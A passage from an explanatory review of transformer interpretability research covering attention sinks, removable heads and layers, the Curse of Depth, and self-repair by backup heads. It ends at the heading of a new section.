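The simplest explanation for a harmless removal is that the part did almost nothing, and the design of transformers makes this plausible. A head can't easily switch off, so many heads learn to direct surplus attention to a token that carries little information. The residual stream tends to grow in magnitude with depth, so a deep layer's output may change it only slightly.

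### Attention with nowhere useful to go

A head compares its query with the keys of n tokens to get n scores, s(1) to s(n), and turns them into attention weights with the softmax function:

weight(j) = exp(s(j)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(n))].

A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so it has to distribute all of its attention even when none of the tokens is useful to it. Its output is then a mixture of irrelevant value vectors. Many heads avoid this by attending to a sink, usually the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. This makes their output close to zero as well.

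*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head which attends strongly to one token, called the sink, can output zero only if that token's value vector is small. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to the sink, and the other tokens' value vectors have length 10. The other tokens then contribute a vector of length 0.5 at most. The head's output is zero only if the sink's contribution cancels that vector, so the sink's value vector can't be longer than 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53.

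*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* uses this behaviour to choose heads for removal. It scores each head by the average attention that the T tokens of a text pay to the first one:

sink score = (1/T) × sum over tokens t of weight(from t to the first token).

The researchers measured the scores on MMLU questions, then zeroed the highest-scoring heads without retraining. They left the first and last layers unchanged. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 34%, and accuracy on GSM8K, which requires written solutions.

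| Model | Multiple choice, intact | 12.5% of heads removed | 25% removed | GSM8K, intact | 12.5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 | 64.1 | 62.4 | 39.2 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 66.9 | 63.1 | 49.1 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 | 64.3 | 60.2 | 86.1 | 31.7 |

Removing an eighth of the heads lowered the multiple-choice averages by less than a point. The choice of heads mattered, since removing the same share based on the size of their weights lowered Llama's average to 51.4%. On these tests, then, the sink heads are nearly idle. With a quarter of the heads removed, Llama's MMLU score fell from 65.3% to 52.4%, a larger loss than the drop in its average. The fall in Qwen's GSM8K score is much harder to reconcile with idle heads.

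### How many heads are inactive at once?

A head can attend to the first token and still have a large output if that token's value vector isn't small. It can also have a small output without an attention sink. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares 12 ways of spotting inactive heads, based on attention weights, value vectors or outputs. The researchers tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. While each model answered MMLU questions, they zeroed the heads that looked inactive, choosing them separately for each input.

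When heads were chosen by how much they attend to the first token, an average of 4.6% could be zeroed while accuracy stayed within 1% of the intact model's. With the best of the other scores, 12.2% could be zeroed. For most models, the best score was the average length of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer. The gap was widest in the OLMo-2 models. In the version trained to follow instructions, 1.5% of heads could be zeroed using first-token attention and 19.5% using the best alternative.

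The 12.2% figure is slightly too high, because it uses the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen on the same test. It also doesn't mean that 12% of the heads could be permanently deleted, since a head that was inactive on one question may have been active on the next. The figure is still far below the 70% of heads that could be removed from OPT-66B. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and the permitted drops in performance differ, but they suggest that small outputs account for only some of the removable heads.

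### Dormant on one text, active on another

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) calls a head active on a token if it adds substantially to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds very little. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on artificial sequences in which certain trigger tokens were followed by a copy of an earlier token. The head attended to the preceding token when it was at a trigger, and to the sink everywhere else. It would look idle if it were tested only on sequences without triggers.

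The same happens in a real model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that the researchers also zeroed three heads of Llama-2-7B, one at a time, and found that the effect on the prediction loss could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, which hosts computer code. Zeroing a head that was dormant on Wikipedia text did not change the loss there. That head is specialised, so pruning it after testing only on encyclopaedia articles could damage the model's performance on code.

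This may help explain Qwen3-4B's loss on GSM8K. The researchers chose which heads to remove by their sink scores on MMLU, so some of them may have been dormant on multiple-choice questions but active while the model wrote out solutions. Measuring the sink scores again during GSM8K would test this.

The location of a model's sink heads can also depend on the test. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the threshold so that 15% of the heads in an OLMo-2 model counted as inactive. By the sink score, these heads were concentrated in the later layers on MMLU, making up more than 60% of layer 23. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, they made up more than half of layer 3. By the score based on output length, each layer's share of inactive heads was similar on every test. That makes it a steadier measure, but the same heads weren't necessarily inactive each time.

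Sinks themselves seem to be useful. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* cites evidence that leaving out the special token at the start of the text can badly damage models that were trained with it, even though many of the heads that attend to it are removable. This is probably because the token lets heads switch off where they aren't needed. Without it, they would have to attend to other tokens and add irrelevant information to the residual stream.

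Some tokens that attract a lot of attention do carry information. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks can act as local sinks but often gather information from the words before them. A head that attends mostly to full stops may be collecting summaries of sentences. The paper suggests identifying empty tokens by their combination of high attention and a short value vector.

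### A model with more heads than it needs

A head can also be active and still be surplus. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied an attention layer simple enough to analyse mathematically. Its input is a sequence of random vectors, and one of them, at a random position, also contains a signal. The signal combines F fixed directions in proportions that vary between sequences. The layer has to output the vector that contains the signal.

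Each of the H heads learns a single vector, scores every token by its dot product with that vector, and applies softmax. The layer then averages over the heads:

output = (1/H) × sum over heads h and tokens j of weight(h, j) × token(j).

There is no residual stream, feed-forward sublayer or value matrix. In training, all heads first move towards the average signal, if it isn't zero. Later they move apart and learn the remaining directions, strongest first.

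In a trained layer with eight heads (H) and four directions (F), the researchers removed heads one at a time, each time choosing the one that seemed least important, and rescaled the output of the rest. They could remove about H − F heads, or four, without a serious loss, leaving roughly one head per direction.

The surplus heads in this model do have an effect, because a head that doesn't match the signal adds noise. Suppose the signal can point in either of two opposite directions. A head tuned to one of them gives the right token a score of 10 when the signal matches and −10 when it is reversed, while four noise tokens score 0. In the reversed case, softmax gives each noise token a weight of almost exactly 0.25, and the head adds their mixture to the average.

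A variant called softmax-1 adds a constant to the denominator, so the weights no longer have to sum to 1:

weight(j) = v × exp(s(j)) / [exp(b) + exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(n))].

With b = 5 and v = 1, the head's weights add up to 0.99 when the signal matches and 0.03 when it is reversed, so a mismatched head contributes almost nothing. The layer learns b for each head, and a shared factor v that compensates for such heads. Another variant, Bayes-softmax, divides by a total over all heads, so the heads that match best receive most of the weight.

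Letting heads switch off doesn't make all of them necessary. About H − F heads are removable with any of the three functions. When more are removed, the error rises more sharply with softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax than with ordinary softmax, and varies more between training runs. With those two functions, the layer relies on all of its necessary heads, which have become more specialised.

The number of heads that survive pruning is also a poor guide to how they divide the work. Under ordinary softmax, each head tends to learn a mixture of directions, whereas Bayes-softmax heads tend to learn one direction each. Likewise, when the signal was an image of a handwritten digit, the softmax heads learned blends of several digits, while the Bayes-softmax heads learned distinct digits.

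The surplus heads here are better described as redundant than idle. It is uncertain how well this carries over to language models, because value matrices and attention sinks give their heads other ways to suppress their output. Sagitova and colleagues also point out that surplus heads do practically no harm in a related model of learning from examples.

### Why deep layers change the stream less

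For layers, the case for idleness starts from normalisation. Most current language models normalise a copy of the stream before each sublayer processes it, a design called pre-layer normalisation (Pre-LN):

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(norm(x(l))).

The normalised input has about the same length at every depth. Unless the weights differ, the output has about the same length too, however long the stream itself has become. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out what follows if each layer adds an independent random vector h of length 1. The squared length of the new stream is

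|x + h|² = |x|² + 2(x·h) + |h|².

The middle term averages zero because independent random vectors are as likely to point in opposing directions as in similar ones. Each layer therefore adds 1 to the squared length, and after L layers the stream's length is about √L.

After 63 layers, the stream's length is 7.9. Layer 64 adds a vector about one eighth as long, which turns the stream by roughly 7 degrees, whereas layer 2 turned it by 45 degrees. Block Influence, the score that *ShortGPT* uses to choose which layers to remove, would be 0.29 for layer 2 and 0.008 for layer 64. A method that removes the lowest-scoring layers would remove layer 64 long before layer 2, although both added vectors of the same length.

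This dilution affects early layers as well. By the end of the 64 layers, the vector from layer 2 is also one eighth as long as the stream, so its direct effect on the final prediction is about the same size as layer 64's. In this simple picture, removing layer 2 does more harm than removing layer 64 only because 62 later layers use its output. According to the same paper, trained layers partly counteract the dilution by producing longer outputs.

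### The Curse of Depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that Pre-LN is the root cause of ineffective deep layers. Their analysis treats the vectors and weights as independent and normally distributed. It shows that σ², the variance of the numbers in the stream, grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. The gradient that connects the last layer to the first can't be larger than the product, over all layers, of

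1 + A/σ(l) + B/σ(l)²,

where A and B are constants. As σ grows, each factor approaches 1, which is the value for a layer that passes on its input unchanged. If the variance grows exponentially, the whole product stays below a fixed limit, however many layers the model has. Sun and colleagues conclude that the deepest layers then do almost nothing.

The paper's abstract says that growth is exponential, but the proof shows only that it is at most exponential. Growth could also be linear, as in the square-root example, and the limit on the gradient would then keep rising with depth. The theory shows how deep layers could become nearly idle, but it doesn't establish that they are in any particular model. Sun and colleagues define the curse as deep layers contributing "significantly less (but not nothing)".

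Their best experimental evidence comes from two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they applied normalisation. In the Pre-LN model, most layers after the first could be removed, one at a time, with negligible loss. In the other model, which normalised after each sublayer, the early layers were removable and the deep ones mattered. So which layers can be removed depends at least partly on the architecture. However, the test was a set of school science questions on which guessing scores 25%, and even a model almost twice as large scored only 40% after fine-tuning. Results from such weak models may not hold for strong ones.

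*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) supports the link with depth. It compared Pre-LN models that differed only in their number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found that the deeper ones used each layer less effectively.

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. In the 130-million-parameter model, this kept the variance in the last layer to about 25, compared with up to 175 without it. It also improved text prediction:

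- A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 8.9 billion tokens, reached a perplexity of 15.71 instead of 17.02.
- A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, reached a loss of 2.50 instead of 2.69, which corresponds to a perplexity about 17% lower.

In the smallest model, removing a deep layer did more damage with scaling than without it, and the damage was spread more evenly over the layers. Sun and colleagues show this effect only at that size.

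The dilution argument doesn't explain these gains. If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, layer l adds a vector of length 1/√l under LayerNorm Scaling. After 63 layers the stream has a length of 2.2, and layer 64 adds only 0.125. That is about one seventeenth of the stream's length, half the share it would add without the scaling. If the method makes deep layers more useful, it must do so by changing what they learn.

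### A small contribution can still matter

A short output or a small angle doesn't prove that a part is idle. A short vector can still change the prediction when the top tokens have close scores, as in the earlier example of a layer with a low Block Influence.

Small effects can also build up over a long text. If a removal gives each of 200 tokens an extra 0.5% chance of ruining a solution, only 37% of the previously correct solutions stay correct. That would lower a GSM8K score from 86.1% to 31.6%, almost exactly the fall in Qwen3-4B after it lost an eighth of its heads. A large loss is therefore possible even if none of the removed heads has an important role, though the calculation doesn't show that this is what happened in Qwen3-4B.

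Many similar layers may also be useful together. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of a language model's loss that depends on depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers. The paper says this is probably because many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, much as repeated measurements do. If the same rule held for removals, going from 32 layers to 31 would raise that part of the loss by about 3%, which most accuracy tests would miss, while removing 16 layers would double it. Every layer would then be contributing, even though the model could do without any one of them. However, the finding comes from comparing models of different depths, and a model trained with 31 layers isn't the same as a 32-layer model with one removed.

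Experiments with very deep models also suggest that layers past a certain depth are not all wasted. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a new way to combine layers, trained models with up to 512 layers. The loss of ordinary Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512. Most of the models in the pruning experiments have 32 to 80 layers.

### Does different training leave fewer removable parts?

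If idle parts result from the design or the training method, changing either should leave fewer of them. Some newer designs give heads an explicit way to switch off. One adds a learned sink parameter to the softmax denominator, much like the constant in softmax-1. Another, gated attention, multiplies each head's output by a gate that depends on the input.

These changes don't always get rid of the old sinks. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model with sink parameters, and warns that hidden sinks may form under gated attention too. A head that a gate has closed is just as inactive as one that attends to a sink, so there is no obvious reason to expect fewer inactive heads at any given moment. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* says it is untested whether the redundancy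 disappears in models with an explicit outlet or just moves to that outlet.

For layers, an independent test found little benefit from LayerNorm Scaling. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens, far more than Sun and colleagues used. Scaling lowered the smaller model's loss from 2.18 to 2.16, but the larger model's loss was 1.97 with scaling and 1.96 without. The scaled models also reached their best performance at an earlier layer than the unscaled ones, so they depended less on their late layers. The original gains may shrink with longer training, though the two set-ups could differ in other ways that matter. *LayerRoPE* also reports that LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the learning rate tuned separately for each method and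 depth.

Growing a model during training worked better for making late layers useful. Kapl and colleagues started with four layers and added more by copying layers from the middle of the network. They also trained a small adapter for each layer to make a prediction from the residual stream at that point. On a task that required tracking variables' values, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers harmed the grown models' predictions substantially more than the ordinary model's.

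The better of the two growing methods raised accuracy on mathematical word problems from 13.8% to 18.6%, while the loss on held-out text stayed at 1.96. A model can therefore learn to make more use of its late layers without becoming better at predicting text overall. This is the clearest evidence here that the number of removable layers depends on how a model was trained. However, it comes from models much smaller than most in the pruning experiments.

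## Do other parts take over the work?

Many of the heads and layers that can be removed with little effect do work in the intact model. Another part may do the same work, either all along (standing redundancy) or only after the first part is removed (self-repair).

### Measuring the overlap

Standing redundancy and self-repair make the same prediction about joint removal: taking out both parts should do more harm than the two separate removals would suggest. The interaction measure expresses this as a number:

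interaction(A, B) = damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B).

Here damage means the fall in the lead. The table applies the measure to the worked example, where the intact lead is 4 points.

| Pair | Damage without A | Damage without the other | Damage without both | Interaction | Other part's output when A goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant heads A and B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | stays at 3 |
| Head A and its stand-in C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | rises from 0 to 3 |
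| Two separate heads that each write 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | stays at 2 |

The result is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3 for both the redundant pair and the stand-in, so the measure shows that the two parts overlap but not how. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart only through the other part's output, either by watching whether it changes when A is removed or by removing A while holding that output at its value in the intact model. In the redundant pair, holding B at 3 leaves the lead at 4. In the stand-in case, holding C at 0 lowers the lead to 1.

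The interaction can also be negative. If B can only use what A supplies, removing A, B, or both loses the same 3 points, and the measure is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3.

Accuracy is a poor basis for this calculation. Suppose the lead is again 4 and two heads independently contribute 3 points each. Removing either head leaves the answer correct, but removing both reduces the lead to −2 and makes the answer wrong. The interaction therefore looks very large when measured by accuracy, even though removing one head doesn't change the other's contribution and the interaction measured by the lead is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0.

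The formula can be rearranged to search for substitutes. Written as [damage(A and C) − damage(A)] − damage(C), it measures how much more C matters once A is gone. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remove a known group of heads, then compare the effect of removing each remaining head with the effect of removing it from the intact model. They prove that scores from the intact model alone can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. In the worked example, C writes nothing while A is present, so removing only C changes nothing, just as removing an irrelevant head would. When the removed group is large, their comparison adds up every interaction between the candidate head and the group, including those among three or more heads, without testing each combination separately.

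### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the first detailed case in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied GPT-2 small on the name task that Li and Janson later used, in which the model has to supply the name that has not been repeated. Three "name mover" heads in the later layers attend to that name and copy it to the output. To check whether they had missed any others, the researchers removed all three at once by mean ablation, using averages from sentences with the same grammatical pattern but unrelated names.

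The lead fell by only 5%, because other heads now wrote the right name to the output. The researchers called the eight with the strongest direct influence "backup name mover heads". Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the removal, so some of the backup was existing overlap. Of the other four, two had copied both names equally, one had favoured the repeated name, and one had seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

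Gong and colleagues measured the same circuit again and found that removing the three name movers lowered the lead from 2.57 to 2.29, or by about 11%. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backup heads were therefore partly redundant, because they already contributed before the removal, and partly dormant, because they contributed more after it. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

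The backups' increased output also affected the answer. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact model, the lead fell by a further 0.57 points. That is only about half of the 1.11-point rise in the backups' direct contribution, perhaps because other parts of the model respond when the backups can't.

The backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to any damage of this size. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, in harm to the task and in overall effect on the output. When they removed the real name movers, a documented backup ranked above another head in 94% of comparisons. When they removed the matched groups, the figure was about 40%, no better than chance. All of this evidence comes from one small model from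 2019 and one kind of sentence.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole attention sublayer at the last token with that sublayer's output on other prompts, using 15 replacements for each prompt.

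For every sublayer, the researchers compared two quantities. The direct effect is what the sublayer's output adds to the top token's logit by itself, which they calculated by passing that output straight through the model's final step. The total effect is the change in the logit when they replaced the output and let the later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because a removal can also disrupt later layers. When they removed attention in layer 18, for example, attention in layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this compensation after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

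The compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a sublayer directly added 3 points to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.9. In the early layers, direct effects were close to zero and were a poor guide to how much a removal would lower the logit.

Only part of the compensation came from other attention sublayers. The rest came from late feed-forward sublayers that suppress the token the model currently favours. When attention stopped promoting that token, they suppressed it less. The feed-forward share of the compensation grew with depth, reaching almost all of it at layer 23 of 32.

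If removing one part makes another push less against the answer, the second part has not taken over the lost work. Suppose that A writes 3, a later part E responds by writing −3, and the rest of the model supplies a lead of 4. Removing A leaves the lead at 4, since E's opposition disappears with it. Removing E alone raises the lead to 7, a damage of −3, and removing both leaves it at 4. The interaction is 0 − 0 − (−3) = 3, the same as for a redundant pair or a stand-in, but here removing both does no damage because E had been cancelling A's work. Studies should therefore report the three terms of the measure along with the total.

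### Repair is partial and noisy

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, used ordinary text, up to a million tokens per model, and removed single heads from models of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They define self-repair as the gap between the change in the right token's logit and the change that the loss of the head's direct effect would produce:

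self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This is a net figure, so the later layers might have added 0.3, or they might have added 0.5 while the removal disrupted something else that had contributed 0.2. The definition also covers only direct effects on the logits. A head that matters through its influence on later heads has little direct effect to lose, so we can't tell from this number alone how much of that influence was lost or repaired.

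Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was seldom complete. The amount varied between heads, and even for a single head it varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the layers after the removed head overcorrected, so the model did better without it. For certain heads with a large direct effect, the size of that effect on a token hardly predicted how much worse the model would do on that token without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

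One of the mechanisms they found is layer normalisation, which involves no substitute at all. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the prediction usually writes in a direction similar to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The new scale S′ is then smaller, and everything that remains gets larger. If nothing but normalisation follows the head,

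change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If a head supplies 0.5 of a logit of 10 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Rescaling alone makes up 0.19 of the lost 0.5, with no change in the output of any other head or neuron.

How often this happens depends on what replaces the head's output. On the tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the ratio was above 1 for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been promoting that token.

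Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for around 30%, but they treat this figure as a rough indication. They had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average. They also describe the figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair.

They also traced the feed-forward response to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most replaced at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. Many of the neurons that compensated most had been lowering the right token's score, and lowered it less after the head was removed. The neurons involved changed with the prompt. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens.

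### Compensation in newer models

Later work suggests that much of the apparent compensation after a part is removed also happens when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven open model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine between the two outputs was about −0.2. If they are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of the first layer's output.

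To test whether the first layer's output causes this response, Patrawala and colleagues scaled that output up or down before it entered the next layer. The opposition grew and shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the first layer's output entirely, the next layer's output pointed in the same direction as the removed output, most strongly in the early layers. This resembles the Hydra effect, but they warn that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that a separate mechanism could be responsible. They also measured only directions in the stream, so their results don't show how much of an answer the next layer preserves.

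The correction is selective. In a typical pair of layers where it occurs, the second layer fully reverses some of the strongest components of the first layer's output and reinforces others. The researchers suggest that a layer produces several possible readings of a token, such as "thousand" and "million" for part of a long number, and that the next layer removes the ones that don't fit the context. They did not test this directly.

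Ahmad and colleagues go furthest in denying that parts take over, arguing from their graded interventions that later units have a fixed dependence on the upstream signal. Within the range of normal activations, they describe a unit's contribution to the verdict as

contribution = own part + slope × strength of the upstream signal.

A negative slope means that the contribution rises as the signal falls. The researchers fitted the lines at three strengths and used them to predict the contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 30%, because their main intervention replaced the signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream as a removal does. They also tested GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach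 followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

This is good evidence against a simple switch, but it doesn't rule out two other explanations. The plotted contributions are averages over hundreds of statements, so they could change gradually even if each statement had a switch that tripped at a different strength. A straight line is also compatible with a substitute that supplies whatever is missing. If C always writes 3 minus what A writes, one can describe C as A's opponent or as its partial stand-in, and both descriptions predict the same numbers. The experiments do support the claim that the dependence exists before any removal, but they cover only one true/false task, and units chosen because their weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

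Direct tests for substitute heads have given weaker results in other models than in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues searched eight models from six architecture families for heads that become more important when known induction heads are removed. Adding these heads to an incomplete set of induction heads worked better than adding random heads in all eight models. It also worked better than adding the next-strongest induction heads, a harder comparison, in five of the eight. In a separate test of 12 cases across four kinds of heads, the growth in a head's importance correlated only weakly with how much repair it carried out, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. Substitutes probably exist beyond the original example, but nobody can yet predict them well.

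Further training may change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the name task increased the self-repair of one name mover head, and suggests that the number of backup heads grew. The score could also have risen simply because fine-tuning made the head's direct effect larger, since repairing the same proportion of a larger effect gives a higher score.

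### Why repair damage that training never caused?

No one removes heads from a model during ordinary training, so it isn't obvious why a model can compensate for their loss. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause. This training technique sets random activations to zero, so the model has to work with parts of itself missing, which would favour backups. But dropout can't be necessary, because the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it and still compensated. The correction between neighbouring layers shows the opposite pattern, as it was missing in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, the two families that Patrawala and colleagues link with dropout.

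McGrath and colleagues offer a variation on this idea. They conjecture that if training updates occasionally break a component accidentally, a model that tolerates such failures would learn more steadily, even though the tolerance has no use after training. None of these experiments tests this conjecture.

The remaining explanations don't require any damage during training. One is rescaling. Normalisation keeps the model's numbers in a workable range, and as a side effect it makes up for some of what was removed. Another is that some parts restrain overconfident predictions. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the score of the correct name, and they speculate that this limits the loss when the model is wrong.

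The arithmetic makes that plausible. Suppose a model choosing between two names lowers its confidence in one from 99.9% to 99%. If that name is right, the prediction loss rises by 0.009. If it is wrong, the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6. Lowering its confidence therefore reduces the average loss if the model is wrong in more than about 0.4% of such cases. According to Ahmad and colleagues, McDougall and colleagues found that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is predicting. Removing the heads that promote that token leaves this one less to suppress, so the lead recovers partly because of a mechanism that is also useful when no heads are removed.

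Rushing and Nanda also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, under which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer improves it where it can. The hypothesis also holds that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing, so a later head does the job.

Some of their evidence supports this account. On more general text, the backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names even when no heads have been removed. They also began to copy the name when the researchers gave them the stream that the name movers normally receive. In GPT-2 medium, some heads had a smaller direct effect when the researchers added three times the head's own output to the stream it reads, as one would expect if the output signals that the work is finished.

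Other evidence counts against this hypothesis as a general explanation. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be repaired. Some circuits also need several steps in a fixed order, which later layers couldn't easily repeat. The hypothesis fits name copying best, where one head can complete the task alone. For most heads, rescaling, reduced opposition and real substitution could all contribute, and a single figure for self-repair combines all three.

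### What removing one part at a time understates

Removing a part on its own can reduce performance by much less than the part normally contributes. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small reduced the lead by 0.28 points, but by about 0.85 when the eight backups could not respond. The first figure alone understates the role of the name movers, which do much of the copying in the intact model. A substitute is even easier to overlook, because removing it while the original is present may cause no loss.

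Rushing and Nanda think this repair does limited harm to searches for important heads. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and because repair is incomplete, those heads still stand out. The risk of missing a head is greater for borderline heads and on narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete.

A pruning ranking can become outdated as soon as the first head is removed. In the worked example, A and C each look safe to cut when removed alone, but cutting both lowers performance by 3 points. A gradient score like that of Michel and colleagues detects the problem if C is a switch that stays off until A fails, but not if C always makes up the difference. Measuring every remaining head again after each removal would reveal C's new importance in both cases, but it would take many more test runs.

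## What do the deeper layers do?

A common answer is that the deeper layers refine a prediction that earlier layers have already formed. Suppose that halfway through the network the model gives "Paris" a probability of 50% and "Lyon" 20%, and that the later layers raise "Paris" to 90%. Removing one of those later layers might lower the 90% to 85%. The model would still answer "Paris", but it would be slightly worse at predicting text. Similarly, when Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of deep layers, scores on exam questions stayed steady while the prediction loss grew.

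### From image networks to transformers

The idea is older than large language models. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers from residual networks, image-recognition models where each layer adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer. The networks still worked, even when training had never left layers out, although they depended heavily on the first layer. Image networks without the running total broke down when layers were deleted.

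Veit and colleagues argued that a residual network behaves like a collection of shallower networks. The reason is easiest to see if each layer just multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. With three layers A, B and C, the output is

(1 + C)(1 + B)(1 + A)x = x + Ax + Bx + Cx + BAx + CAx + CBx + CBAx.

Each of the eight terms is a route through the network that uses some layers and bypasses the others. Deleting B removes the four routes that pass through it. If every layer adds 10% of its input in the same direction, the output falls from 1.331 to 1.21 times x, so the network loses half of its routes but only 9% of its output. A plain chain has only one route, CBAx, which passes through every layer. Real layers aren't simple multiplications, so the expansion is only a rough guide to a transformer.

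Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the deletion experiment in transformers. Again, only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other barely raised perplexity. But Men and colleagues found that deleting the last layer of Llama-2-7B nearly doubled its perplexity.

Belrose and colleagues took the earlier results on image networks as strong evidence that neighbouring layers hold similar representations. But deletion alone can't show this, because removing a layer that makes a small, separate contribution would do just as little damage.

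### Deleting layers and swapping them

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, compared deleting a layer with swapping two neighbouring layers. They tested both interventions on every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using a million tokens of text. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions.

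That range can't apply to the first layer. Deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model and spread the predictions over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Most of the robustness was in the middle layers, but even there, a model that keeps 95% of its top predictions changes one token in 20.

Swapping did less harm than deleting. To see why that matters, let f and g stand for two neighbouring layers and x for the vector that enters the first of them:

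- normal order: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))
- swapped: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))
- side by side: x + f(x) + g(x)
- first layer deleted: x + g(x)

If neither layer's output depends on what the other adds, the first three results are identical, and only the deletion loses a layer's contribution. Suppose f adds 2 points to the right answer's lead and g adds 3, whatever their input. The lead grows by 5 in either order, but only by 3 if f is deleted. So if swapping middle layers harms a model less than deleting them, those layers are contributing something, and their order matters less than their presence. Lad and colleagues take the result as a sign that some operations can be done in either order, but say this needs more experiments.

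*Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* describes a method that runs pairs of consecutive layers in parallel, so the second layer in a pair never receives the output of the first. Without retraining, Llama-2-7B processed text 1.19 times as fast with this method, and its average benchmark accuracy fell by only 1.5%. A model's effective depth, roughly the number of steps that must happen in sequence, can therefore be smaller than its number of layers.

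This independence probably doesn't hold in every model. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers in five model families partly cancel the previous layer's output, which they can't do without receiving that output. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this correction, so swapping its layers may do unusually little damage.

### Four proposed stages

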